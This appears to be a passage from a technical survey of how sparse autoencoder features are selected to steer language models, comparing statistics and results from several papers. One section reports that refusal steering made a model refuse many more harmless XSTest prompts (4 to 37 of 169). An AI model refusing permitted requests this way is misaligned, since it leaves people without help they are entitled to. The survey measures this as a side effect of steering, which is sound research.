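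The ranking of activation sources was more stable than their scores. When Ye and colleagues chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested on another, activations from the last prompt token still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than activations averaged over the answer in every model. A more lenient judge, however, raised the averages for these two sources to about 0.84 and 0.63, so the best source scored only a third higher than the worst, rather than more than twice as high.

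These averages mostly reflect methods that use no SAE. The Llama and Gemma scores each combine five ways of building a vector, only one of which uses an SAE. The other four work directly on the activations, using means or principal components (the main directions of variation). The Qwen scores include no SAE method, because the team found no suitable SAE dictionary. SAE features therefore account for about 13% of the three-model average. The appendix gives separate SAE results only for Gemma, where the method looks for features active across the whole batch of source texts and reports the best one.

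| Source text | Tokens read | Average | Persona or style | Refusal | Everyday things | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.702 | 0.833 | 0.588 | 0.761 | 0.629 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.490 | 0.864 | 0.100 | 0.380 | 0.614 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.100 | 0.785 | 0.614 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.532 | 0.864 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.614 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.232 | 0.170 | 0.588 | 0.028 | 0.143 |
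| Answer only | Mean | 0.207 | 0.333 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.343 |

The SAE results follow the overall pattern, with a wider gap (0.702 versus 0.207). For persona and style, though, averaging over the prompt did slightly better than using its last token. The choice of token matters much more for refusal, but that result comes from a single target with 80 test questions.

### Why the moment before might steer better

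Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model is about to do. At the last token of the prompt, the model is in what they call an execution-boundary state, where it has processed the instruction and is about to carry it out. After the answer, the activations may record that coffee came up without containing anything that would make the model mention it again. An average over an answer mixes both kinds of state, because each token in the middle of an emoji-heavy reply follows some text in that style and precedes more of it.

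To test this account, they wrote prompts that stop right before the target. For dogs, one ends with the unfinished reply "Mornings feel easier when I see my". Some versions began with an instruction, some with three worked examples, and some with both. Reading the last token of the combined version gave 0.389 in Llama, 0.640 in Qwen and 0.625 in Gemma, better than the plain prompts in all three models. But examples without an instruction gave only 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281, so stopping just before the target is not enough by itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that the examples alone may not reliably prepare the model to produce the target.

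They also tested steering on 16 tasks with short, definite answers, such as giving the antonym of "big". Steering worked far better with activations recorded before the answer than with activations averaged over text that included it. The texts with answers also had no instruction or worked examples, so timing was not the only difference.

In another test, they took vectors built from prompts with answers and removed the component along an execution-boundary direction. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, and by 0.08 and 0.19 in the other two models. The answer-based vectors evidently contained some of the same signal. However, removing any direction that steers towards the target would probably weaken them, so the drop only modestly supports the timing explanation.

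### Tail subtraction

An execution-boundary state also represents things that have nothing to do with the target, such as the chat format, the question and the half-finished sentence. Tail subtraction removes them in three steps:

1. Run the full prompt, with its instruction and examples, and record the last token.
2. Run only the final question and unfinished reply, and record the same token.
3. Subtract the second record from the first, and build the steering vector from these differences.

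The two records are often similar, with average cosines of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. For vectors built by averaging, using tail subtraction instead of subtracting ordinary negative examples raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen. For principal-component vectors, success rose by about 0.1.

The shortened prompt has the same question and closing words as the full one but differs in length and number of turns, so features that respond to either could remain after the subtraction. Ye and colleagues did not apply the method to SAE features. Anyone who does should encode the two records separately and then subtract the feature activations, because an SAE's encoder has thresholds and is trained on ordinary activations, not differences between them.

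### The case for generated tokens

Cho and colleagues, by contrast, argue that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, and that features for steering should be selected using activations on the tokens it generates. They adapted three rival methods to use generated tokens and report that all three improved. Their tables give scores only for the adapted versions, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

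The two groups differ in several respects besides the tokens they read. Ye and colleagues fed the model finished answers, all showing the target, and used activations from the last token or an average. Cho and colleagues let the model write its own answers, compared successful ones with failures, and mostly used maximum pooling. A feature that only tracks an answer's topic gains little when successes are compared with failures on the same topic. Maximum pooling can also pick out a brief activation mid-answer, just before the model continues the behaviour, which an average would blur. Ye and colleagues wanted new behaviour on unrelated questions, while Cho and colleagues wanted better performance on a given task.

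For short answers, the two positions may coincide. A model produces its first answer token from the residual stream at the last prompt token, which is where Cho and colleagues begin steering. On MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias, the whole answer is one token, so the activation that produces it is at the position where Ye and colleagues had their best results with plain prompts. The disagreement remains for longer answers. Settling it would require computing the same SAE statistic twice, once at the last prompt token and once over the model's own generated tokens, with everything else held fixed.

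## Scoring features by how their activations differ

After recording the activations, the experimenter has to choose a selection statistic. Some statistics measure how strongly a feature is active, some how often, and others how well its activation predicts the behaviour. They can rank quite different features highest, even on the same data.

### Differences in average activation

The simplest statistic is the difference in means from the film-review example:

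sᵢ = āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻

Its sign shows whether to add the feature's direction or subtract it.

A feature's mean activation combines how often it fires with how strongly. A feature with an activation of 30 on a tenth of the positive texts has a mean of 3, and so does one with an activation of 3 on all of them. The rare feature's mean is much less reliable. In a sample of 50 texts, it would fire on about five, give or take two, so its measured mean could easily be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.3. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of models that control robots, includes an SAE method that addresses this by dropping features that fire too rarely, and those that fire about equally in both sets, before averaging.

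The difference in means also depends on the SAE's arbitrary units, so doubling the scale of a feature's activations doubles its score.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, divide the difference by the variance within the two sets. Their method, SDCV, uses the score

sᵢ = |āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻| / (σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻²)

where σᵢ⁺² and σᵢ⁻² are the variances of feature i's activation on the positive and negative texts. The aim is to penalise features whose difference comes from a few outliers. Take two features that both average 3.0 on positive texts and 0.5 on negative ones. If one has a variance of 1 in each set and the other has a variance of 4, they score 1.25 and 0.31.

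But variance is in squared units, so the division overcorrects for scale. Doubling a feature's activations doubles the difference and quadruples the variances, which halves the score. Dividing by a standard deviation would cancel the units. The formula can also give rare features high scores. If a feature has activation s on a share p of the positive texts and zero on all other texts, the difference is ps and the variance is s²p(1 − p). The score is then 1/(s(1 − p)), which stays close to 1/s however small p becomes. A weak feature that fires on one positive text in a thousand can therefore outrank a strong, common one, unless the experimenter also sets a minimum firing rate.

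SDCV keeps the features that it does not select. It multiplies the activations of the top k features by a factor m, decodes the result, adds the reconstruction error back, and computes a steering vector from the altered activations. For a mean-difference vector, this works out as

v = v_CAA + (m − 1) Σ (āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻)dᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected features. With m = 10, those features have ten times their ordinary weight and everything else is unchanged.

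Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the wanted behaviour. With mean-difference vectors, SDCV raised this gain from 20 to 36 points for political speech, from 18 to 24 for sycophancy and from 28 to 30 for corrigibility. The average gain over the six concepts rose from 19.0 to 25.7 points with these vectors, and from 9.7 to 18.7 with vectors taken from a linear classifier. The answers stayed about as relevant to their topics as before.

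The abstract gives the improvement as 4 to 16 points, although corrigibility improved by only 2. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so 2 points is one answer and 16 points is eight. Some of the improvement may come from the team's search over 35 combinations of k and m, settings that ordinary vectors do not have. When they amplified features outside the top k instead, success usually fell but sometimes held steady, so the score probably missed some useful features.

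### Counting how often a feature fires

A firing rate ignores strength altogether:

pᵢ = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ(xⱼ) > ε]

The bracket equals 1 if feature i's activation on text j exceeds a tiny threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. Duan reads only the final token of each text and sets ε to 0.000001. The selection statistic is the difference pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻. No outlier can dominate it, because each text counts at most once. But a feature with an activation of 3.0 on every positive text and 0.5 on every negative one scores zero, because both values exceed ε. Some methods therefore look for agreement across tests or examples instead of relying on one score. STA keeps the features that pass tests of both strength and frequency, and SAIF counts votes over paired examples.

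A rise in firing rate from 0 to 0.1 gets the same score as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats them differently:

jᵢ = H(mᵢ) − ½H(pᵢ⁺) − ½H(pᵢ⁻)

Here mᵢ is the average of the two firing rates, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of an event with probability p. If the two sets are equally large, jᵢ is how much knowing whether the feature fires on a text reduces, on average, the uncertainty about which set the text came from. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

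Suppose feature X fires on 10% of positive texts and no negative ones, while feature Y fires on 95% of positive texts and 80% of negative ones. For X, the divergence is H(0.05) − ½H(0.10) − ½H(0) ≈ 0.286 − 0.235 − 0, or about 0.052 bits when calculated from unrounded terms. For Y, it is H(0.875) − ½H(0.95) − ½H(0.80) ≈ 0.544 − 0.143 − 0.361, or about 0.039 bits. In the table, both features are assumed to have an activation of exactly 1 whenever they fire.

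| Statistic | X | Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | Y |
| Difference in means | 0.10 | 0.15 | Y |
| SDCV score | 1.11 | 0.72 | X |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.052 | 0.039 | X |

If X fired with an activation of 2, two of these rankings would reverse. Its difference in means would rise to 0.20, above Y's, and its SDCV score would fall to 0.56, below Y's. The two statistics that use only firing rates would not change.

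The disagreement is about what makes a feature informative. Among 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts, X fires on 100, all of them positive. Y fires on 950 positive and 800 negative texts, so a text on which it fires is positive only 54% of the time. X is the more reliable indicator of positive text, but it doesn't fire on 90% of the positive texts. The formulas can't determine which feature steers better. That requires a steering experiment, such as the comparison of statistics by Liu and colleagues.

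### Mutual information

The divergence is a special case of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an activation Zᵢ and a behaviour B, it is

I(Zᵢ; B) = Σ P(z, b) log [P(z, b) / (P(z)P(b))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of activation and behaviour. With full activations instead of on-or-off values, mutual information can detect patterns that averages miss. Take a feature with an activation of 2 on every positive text, 0 on half the negative texts and 4 on the other half. Both sets average 2, so the difference in means is zero, yet the activation identifies the set every time and the mutual information is 1 bit. The drawback is that mutual information has no sign, so it does not show whether to strengthen the feature or weaken it.

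Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, use this statistic in a method called SpARE. They gave models questions along with passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, and sorted the cases by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. Every prompt contained a conflict, so the sorting reflects what the model did rather than what kind of text it read. The method then has four steps:

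1. Record the SAE activations at the last prompt token, and estimate each feature's mutual information with the choice of source.
2. Keep the highest-scoring features until they account for a set share of the layer's total mutual information. The share was 7% for Llama 3 8B and 1% for Gemma 2 9B.
3. Assign each feature to the source for which its mean activation is higher. The feature that averages 2 in both sets would pass the previous step and then drop out here.
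4. To steer towards memory, reduce the passage features by up to their usual level, but never by more than their current activation. Raise the memory features to their usual level and no further. Then multiply the whole edit by a steering coefficient.

On a dataset of such conflicts, steering Llama 3 8B towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 26.6% to 47.5%. Steering it towards the passage raised the share of passage-based answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. Activation addition reached 37.9% for memory and 51.9% for the passage. About 128 examples were enough to estimate the mutual information, and adding more examples helped only slightly.

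The rule in step 4 was essential. When Zhao, Devoto and colleagues applied the same edit to every input, regardless of its activations, steering had almost no effect. Adding the wanted features without removing the others did worse than no steering. The results therefore support the selection and the edit together, but don't show how much mutual information contributed.

### Correlation with success

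CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, needs no contrasting texts. The model answers benchmark questions, and each answer gets a label y of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For each feature, the method takes the maximum activation over the generated tokens, z, and computes its Pearson correlation with the label:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

The units cancel, so doubling a feature's activations does not change its score. If successes and failures are equally common, and features X and Y separate them as they separated the two sets of texts, the two features score almost the same, at 0.229 and 0.227.

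Correlation also takes little computation. It needs only a count and running totals of z, z², y, y² and zy, so the experimenter can discard each activation after adding it to the totals. With 4,000 samples, the whole procedure, including evaluation, took about nine minutes on one graphics card.

A high correlation doesn't show that a feature helps. On an exam that covers many subjects, a feature may correlate with success because it marks a subject that the model finds easy. Amplifying it would not make the other subjects any easier. Cho and colleagues therefore treat correlation as a way to find candidates and use intervention to test them. The method comes in three versions:

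- CorrSteer-S uses the single feature with the highest correlation in the whole model.
- CorrSteer-A uses the top feature from every layer except the first, which makes 25 features in Gemma 2 2B.
- CorrSteer-P begins with the same features as CorrSteer-A, steers with each one alone on a validation set, and keeps only those that improve accuracy.

All three use only positive correlations. The weight of each feature is its mean activation on the successful samples:

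cᵢ = (1/n₊) Σ zᵢⱼ

where the sum covers the n₊ successes. Failures do not enter this formula. The method adds cᵢdᵢ at the feature's layer, from the last prompt token onwards.

The table gives average results for Gemma 2 2B, in per cent. The HarmBench row shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The ambiguous BBQ questions do not contain enough information to answer, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

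| Benchmark | Unsteered | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 35.3 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 62.1 | – |
| HarmBench | 46.6 | 46.6 | 66.1 | 73.8 | – |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 40.3 | 47.0 |

CorrSteer-A, which skips the intervention test, produced the headline gains of 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench. The test improved results on ambiguous BBQ questions and avoided most of the damage on GSM8K, where CorrSteer-A's results had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. On HarmBench, the test used little data. The 27% training share was 108 prompts, so the 3% validation share was only about 12, and CorrSteer-P's refusal rate had a standard deviation of 20 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, CorrSteer-A raised the MMLU score by only 0.3 points.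 On Gemma, an adapted version of SpARE scored within about half a point of CorrSteer-A on MMLU.

Much of the MMLU gain in Gemma probably comes from getting the model to answer in the required format. The unsteered model sometimes produces something other than A, B, C or D. In one run, forcing it to choose among the four letters raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, about three quarters of the gain from CorrSteer-A, which reached 56.3%. Cho and colleagues argue that knowledge matters more, because they kept 89% of the average gain after removing the features for punctuation, code and other formatting. But a feature may make the model more likely to answer with a letter even if it is labelled "chemistry".

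The control experiments confirm that the choice of features matters, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because they are easy to beat. The unsteered model scores 52.2% on MMLU. Accuracy fell to 6.3% with randomly chosen features and to 6.2% with features chosen from shuffled success labels, so these edits mostly wrecked the model's output.

### What CorrSteer changes besides the target

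Cho and colleagues measure damage with a side effect ratio, which is the number of answers that steering turns from right to wrong divided by the number it changes in either direction. On MMLU, CorrSteer-A corrected 697 answers on average and made 182 right answers wrong, a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, a ratio of 0.41. Their net gains were almost equal, at 515 and 508 answers, but fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers.

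Cho and colleagues report that CorrSteer-P had a lower ratio than fine-tuning on all three benchmarks where they tested both. CorrSteer-A had a higher ratio than fine-tuning on GSM8K (0.74 compared with 0.65). The ratio covers only the target benchmark, so it does not measure abilities lost elsewhere.

Steering towards refusal also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. In one run, Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength and measured refusals on HarmBench and on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous.

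| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 (default) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The paper describes over-refusal as low, but at the default strength, the number of safe prompts refused rose from 4 to 37 out of 169. The overall XSTest score doesn't show this increase because it also counts refusals of unsafe prompts as correct. That score rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.0% on average.

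In CorrSteer, subtracting features that correlate with failure did not help. Doing so in every layer reduced accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer from 75.4% to 12.2%. SpARE, by contrast, depended on removing unwanted features. This may be because SpARE limits each reduction to the feature's current activation, while CorrSteer subtracts a fixed amount even where the feature is inactive.

### Choosing features together with DESSIRT

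A ranking by any of these statistics scores each feature separately, so its top entries may be near-duplicates. Hirofumi Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* introduces DESSIRT, a method that takes the overlap into account. Its objective is the sum of the Jensen-Shannon divergences over all features,

J = Σ jᵢ

where each jᵢ compares a feature's firing rate on a starting set of texts with its rate on a target set. The aim is to find a steering vector that brings the starting rates close to the target rates, which makes J small.

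DESSIRT predicts the new firing rates without running the language model. It treats each rate as a smooth S-shaped function of the input to the feature's encoder. A small push u on that input changes a firing rate p by about p(1 − p)u, up to a constant. The predicted change is largest for features that fire on half the texts and zero for those that fire on none or all of them. The slope of the divergence is

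∂jᵢ/∂u = ½p(1 − p)[H′(m) − H′(p)]

where p is the starting rate, m is its average with the target rate, and H′(p) = log₂((1 − p)/p).

Ranking features by this slope can reverse their ranking by divergence. If the negative texts are the starting set, Y's slope is ½ × 0.16 × (−2.81 + 2) = −0.065, so pushing Y brings the two sets closer. X has the higher divergence, but it never fires on the negative texts, so its slope is zero. Under the approximation, X is too far from its threshold for a small push to matter.

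For a steering vector v = Σ zᵢdᵢ, the method passes v through the encoder to predict its effect on every feature, including features that are not in the vector. Keeping terms up to the second order gives a quadratic function of the weights z:

J(z) ≈ J(0) + tᵀz + ½zᵀQz

The vector t contains the slope for each feature, and the matrix Q contains the curvatures and the interactions between pairs. For a fixed group of features, the best weights are −Q⁻¹t, with t and Q restricted to that group. DESSIRT builds the group one feature at a time:

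1. For each candidate, compute the slope e that remains after the features already chosen have taken their best weights, and the corresponding curvature q.
2. Add the candidate with the largest predicted reduction in J, which is e²/2q.
3. Recompute all the weights, and repeat until the group reaches the chosen size.

Suppose three features have slopes of −4, −3.8 and −2, and each has a curvature of 4. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is 3.8, because they nearly coincide, and feature 3 interacts with neither. Individually, the three features would reduce J by 2, 1.8 and 0.5, so a ranking by individual scores would choose feature 2 second, even though it nearly duplicates feature 1. DESSIRT chooses feature 1 first and gives it a weight of 1, which changes the slope of feature 2 to −3.8 + 3.8 × 1 = 0. Adding feature 2 would then not reduce J any further, so DESSIRT chooses feature 3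 next.

The quadratic is also unreliable when q is close to zero, because the best weight is then enormous, and when q is negative, because the quadratic then has no minimum. DESSIRT therefore computes a second quadratic, which estimates how far a candidate would move the firing rates away from those of ordinary text, and rejects candidates for which this estimate exceeds a limit. This is meant to keep the output fluent. The limit applies to each new feature and not to the finished vector, and a lower limit did not always produce better text. The experimenter still has to tune the overall steering coefficient by hand, because the constant in the firing-rate approximation is unknown.

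### Seven types of question

Morise tested the method by asking models to write one question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. The prompt did not specify the type of question, so steering had to produce the intended one of seven types: criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives. Another model generated 16,000 example questions of each type, and a judge model discarded those that did not fit their type, leaving between 10,164 and 15,701 per type. The example questions of all seven types together served as the ordinary text for the budget.

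The same judge model then classified the steered questions on 200 new topics and rated their fluency and format from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's questions that were of the intended type at layer 31, using the best setting with an average format rating of at least 4.9. The last column shows the share for a prompt that simply asked for that type.

| Question type | DESSIRT | SDCV | Prompt |
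|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 100.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Implementation | 100.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 94.0% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

DESSIRT averages 94.6% and SDCV 88.4%, but most of the gap comes from scope. Without scope, the averages are 94.9% and 93.2%. At layer 20, the two methods are nearly equal, at 86.5% and 85.8%. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because they use the best setting found on the test topics.

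On Llama 3.1 8B, where the minimum format rating was 4.5, the differences were larger. DESSIRT beat SDCV 85% to 49% on evidence and 90% to 57% on alternatives, but lost 50% to 73% on scope. DESSIRT reached only 44% on causes, while the prompt reached 86%. Morise suggests that the model rarely asks some types of question unprompted, so steering has to push it further from its normal behaviour.

A simpler version, DESSIRT-1, uses only the slopes. Morise used it to steer Llama towards safe answers on 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. With ten features, DESSIRT-1 had the highest overall safety score of the methods tested. Only four of the ten features responded to dangerous content or to phrases of agreement and refusal, while the other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". DESSIRT-1's highly ranked features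 were spread across the whole range of firing rates, whereas SDCV's mostly fired at very different rates on safe and unsafe texts.

DESSIRT falls between statistical selection and optimisation. It minimises an objective using first and second derivatives, as some training methods do, but the objective is a formula built from firing rates and the SAE's weights, and the method does not backpropagate through the language model. The formula does not include the later layers or the model's output. Morise checked the later layers separately by adding the vector at a single token. Through layer 31, the last, divergence from the target texts varied with steering strength in a similar way and reached its minimum at roughly the same strength. Little of the effect carried over to the next token.

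## Selecting features by agreement across examples, tests and dictionaries

A feature can top a ranking because of a few unusual texts, a quirk of the selection statistic or an accident in the SAE's training. Consensus selection is meant to screen out such features by requiring some kind of agreement. The term covers a family of rules, not a single algorithm. A rule may consider how many examples activate a feature, whether the feature passes several tests, or whether it appears in several separately trained dictionaries.

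### Votes over paired texts

SAIF is a method for making a model follow an instruction, such as translating a sentence into French, when the prompt does not contain it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, use 800 pairs of texts. One text in each pair ends with the instruction, and the other is the same text without it. For feature i and pair j, they compute

Δᵢⱼ = 1[aᵢ > 0 with the instruction] − 1[aᵢ > 0 without it]

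Each pair contributes +1 if the instruction switches the feature on, −1 if it switches the feature off, and 0 if it does neither.

The average of these votes would simply be the difference in firing rates. SAIF's score, however, counts only the +1s:

cᵢ = (1/N) Σ 1[Δᵢⱼ > 0]

Pairs in which the instruction switches the feature off do not lower the score. Suppose a feature is active on half of all texts, whether or not they contain the instruction. It will switch on in about 200 of the 800 pairs and off in about 200 others, so it scores about 0.25. A feature that switches on in 160 pairs and never switches off scores 0.20 and ranks lower. If votes were signed, so that each pair in which a feature switches off subtracted one vote, the scores would be about 0 and 0.20.

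He et al. also look for agreement across wordings. They found that a vector built from one phrasing of an instruction barely worked for a paraphrase, so they wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. If the pairs divide evenly among the six, a feature tied to one wording can score at most 0.17, but one that responds only to English wordings can still reach 0.5.

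The method keeps the 15 highest-scoring features, the number that worked best for steering in the team's tests. For French translation, the second-ranked feature promotes the word "French" and the 13th promotes French words such as "bienfaits". But the 14th promotes "here" and "Below", and the 15th promotes names from computer code. If these last two respond to instructions in general, a vote cannot remove them, because every pair compares a prompt that has an instruction with one that has none. Comparing "translate this" with "summarise this" would be a better test of what is specific to translation.

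The SAE method in the source comparison by Ye and colleagues shortlists features that are active across the whole batch of source texts, without counting votes. The team then steered with each shortlisted feature separately and chose the best by its effect on behaviour.

Reporting the best of several candidates inflates the score unless the experimenter retests the winner on fresh questions. If ten features each had a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates on 100 questions would vary by about five points. The best would score about 58% on average, assuming independent errors. Ye and colleagues describe a held-out check of layers and strengths, but do not mention checking the choice of feature.

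### Why unanimity needs a negative set

Requiring a feature to be active on every text is a good way to exclude features that fire only some of the time. A feature active on half of ordinary texts has a 0.5²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of firing on all of 20 independent texts. For a feature active on 90%, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A feature that responds to something in every text, such as punctuation, always passes.

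Adding more texts does not remove features that are always active, and it can remove useful ones. A feature that fires on 95% of the texts showing the wanted behaviour has a 36% chance of firing on all of 20 such texts, but only a 0.6% chance of firing on all of 100. The rule therefore needs a second set of texts, without the behaviour, to identify the features that fire on every text.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use random tokens as this second set. Their method looks for features specific to one language and needs no translations or texts in other languages:

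1. Collect sentences in the target language, 100 by default.
2. For each sentence, draw a sequence of random tokens of similar length from the model's vocabulary.
3. Encode every token with the SAE, and average each feature's activations over the sequence. A feature counts as active if this average is above zero, so one active token is enough.
4. List the features that are active on at least a share τ of the sentences. The default is τ = 1, or every sentence.
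5. Remove the features that are active on at least the same share of the random sequences.

If many features remain, the method keeps only those with the highest mean activations on the target language. It then adds up the features' decoder directions, weighted by these means, and rescales the sum to length 1 to get the steering vector.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost all the features that fired on every sentence also fired on every random sequence, so selecting by agreement among examples alone mostly yielded features unrelated to the language. Removing those features usually left fewer than five per language. When Wong and colleagues skipped this step, the share of outputs in the right language fell about 18-fold, even after they retuned the other settings.

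In the main test, models had to translate an English sentence from a prompt that did not name the target language. The score is the percentage of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs, which measures their overlap with a reference translation. The table shows averages over twelve languages and three datasets.

| Model | LangFIR | Mean difference | Mean difference with SAE | Prompt naming the language |
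|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 34.7 |

LangFIR does only slightly better than the plain mean difference, but the mean difference needs parallel sentences in several languages. Prompting did better than both on this task. When the model instead had to read a long English passage and answer a question about it in another language, LangFIR averaged 19.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and prompting averaged 10.8. Prompted models almost always answered in English.

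The filter has two weak points. At τ = 1, a feature that fires on all 100 sentences and on 99 of the 100 random sequences passes, although it barely distinguishes between them. A lower threshold for the random sequences would remove it. Random tokens also have no grammar, so a feature that responds to grammatical text in any language could pass. Such features seem to be uncommon among the strongest features for languages other than English. In tests on five languages, the top features for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese each responded strongly to their own language and hardly at all to the other four. The top English feature was barely active even on English text.

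### Passing two tests at once

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Steering Target Atoms (STA), which selects features only when two statistics agree. The method uses questions that each have a safe and an unsafe answer, and averages each feature's activations over the tokens of each answer. Between the two kinds of answer, a feature's difference in mean activation, Δa, must be at least α, and its difference in firing rate, Δf, must be at least β. Features that meet both thresholds get the weight Δa in the steering vector, and all others get zero.

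The table applies the rule to four invented features, with α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Activation on positive texts | Activation on negative texts | Δa | Δf | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on all | 0 on all | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 30 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 0 on all | 3.0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.1 on all | 0 on all | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 on all | 0.5 on all | 2.5 | 0 | No |

The frequency test removes the second feature, whose mean depends on a few texts, and the amplitude test removes the third, which is too weak to matter much. But the rule also discards the fourth feature, whose strength perfectly separates the two sets.

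The thresholds determine how strict the rule is. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set α and β to keep the top 35% of each ranking. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, two unrelated tests at that level would keep about 2,000 features, and two tests that always agreed would keep about 5,700. With these settings, STA is closer to trimming the mean difference than to picking out a few features. In another experiment, the team used the top 4%, which would keep between about 26 and 655 features under the same two assumptions.

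Agreement between the two tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same texts. If the safe answers happen to be more formal, a feature for formal language will be both stronger and more frequent on them. Small samples also affect both tests. With four pairs of answers, Δf can only be a multiple of 0.25. On one of two safety benchmarks, STA did slightly worse than the plain mean difference until it had more than 32 pairs.

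STA's published formula also adds the decoder's offset, b_dec, to the steering vector, which is odd because the offset would cancel in a difference between two reconstructions. Including it adds the same fixed vector for every behaviour.

A second test is more useful when it measures something different from the first. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) begins with the 300 features whose firing rates differ most between task prompts and neutral prompts. It then clamps each feature, adds up the absolute changes in the model's output probabilities over all tokens, and discards features with a total below 0.01. This threshold removes only features that have almost no effect on the output, since a total of 0.01 means that half a percentage point of probability has moved between tokens. The test also does not measure whether the change favours the wanted behaviour.

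### Chance findings among thousands of features

If none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary is related to a behaviour, testing each one at the 5% level will still select about 819 of them. If 100 features are related and the test selects them all, it will also select about 814 unrelated ones, so 89% of the selected features will be unrelated to the behaviour.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. In a paired vote, if an instruction has no effect on a feature, each change of state is equally likely to switch it on or off. The probability that all 12 out of 12 changes switch it on is 1 in 4,096, so if every feature changed state 12 times, about four would switch on every time by chance. Even a feature that always switches on needs at least 19 changes to meet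 the corrected level.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than most shortlists need. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives in the list. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k features. Here m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share. With q = 0.1 and 16,384 tests, the 100th p-value in a list of 100 features must be at most about 0.0006. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this procedure to choose features for factual questions.

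*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) avoids p-values by pairing each feature with an artificial one, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but adds no information about the label that the originals lack. The method fits one classifier to all the originals and knockoffs, then subtracts each knockoff's absolute weight from that of its original. If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative differences is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false.

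Enkhbayar applied this to film-review sentiment in Pythia 70M, a small open model. The method kept 129 of the 512 most active features, with a target of at most 10% false positives. Keeping 129 features met that target only if no more than 11 other features had an equally large negative result.

The procedure limits false positives among the features it keeps but does not measure how many real features it misses, so the paper is wrong to conclude that the other 75% are noise or spurious. A near-duplicate of a kept feature, for example, adds little to the classifier and may well fail the test. The limit on false positives also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor match for SAE activations because they are often exactly zero.

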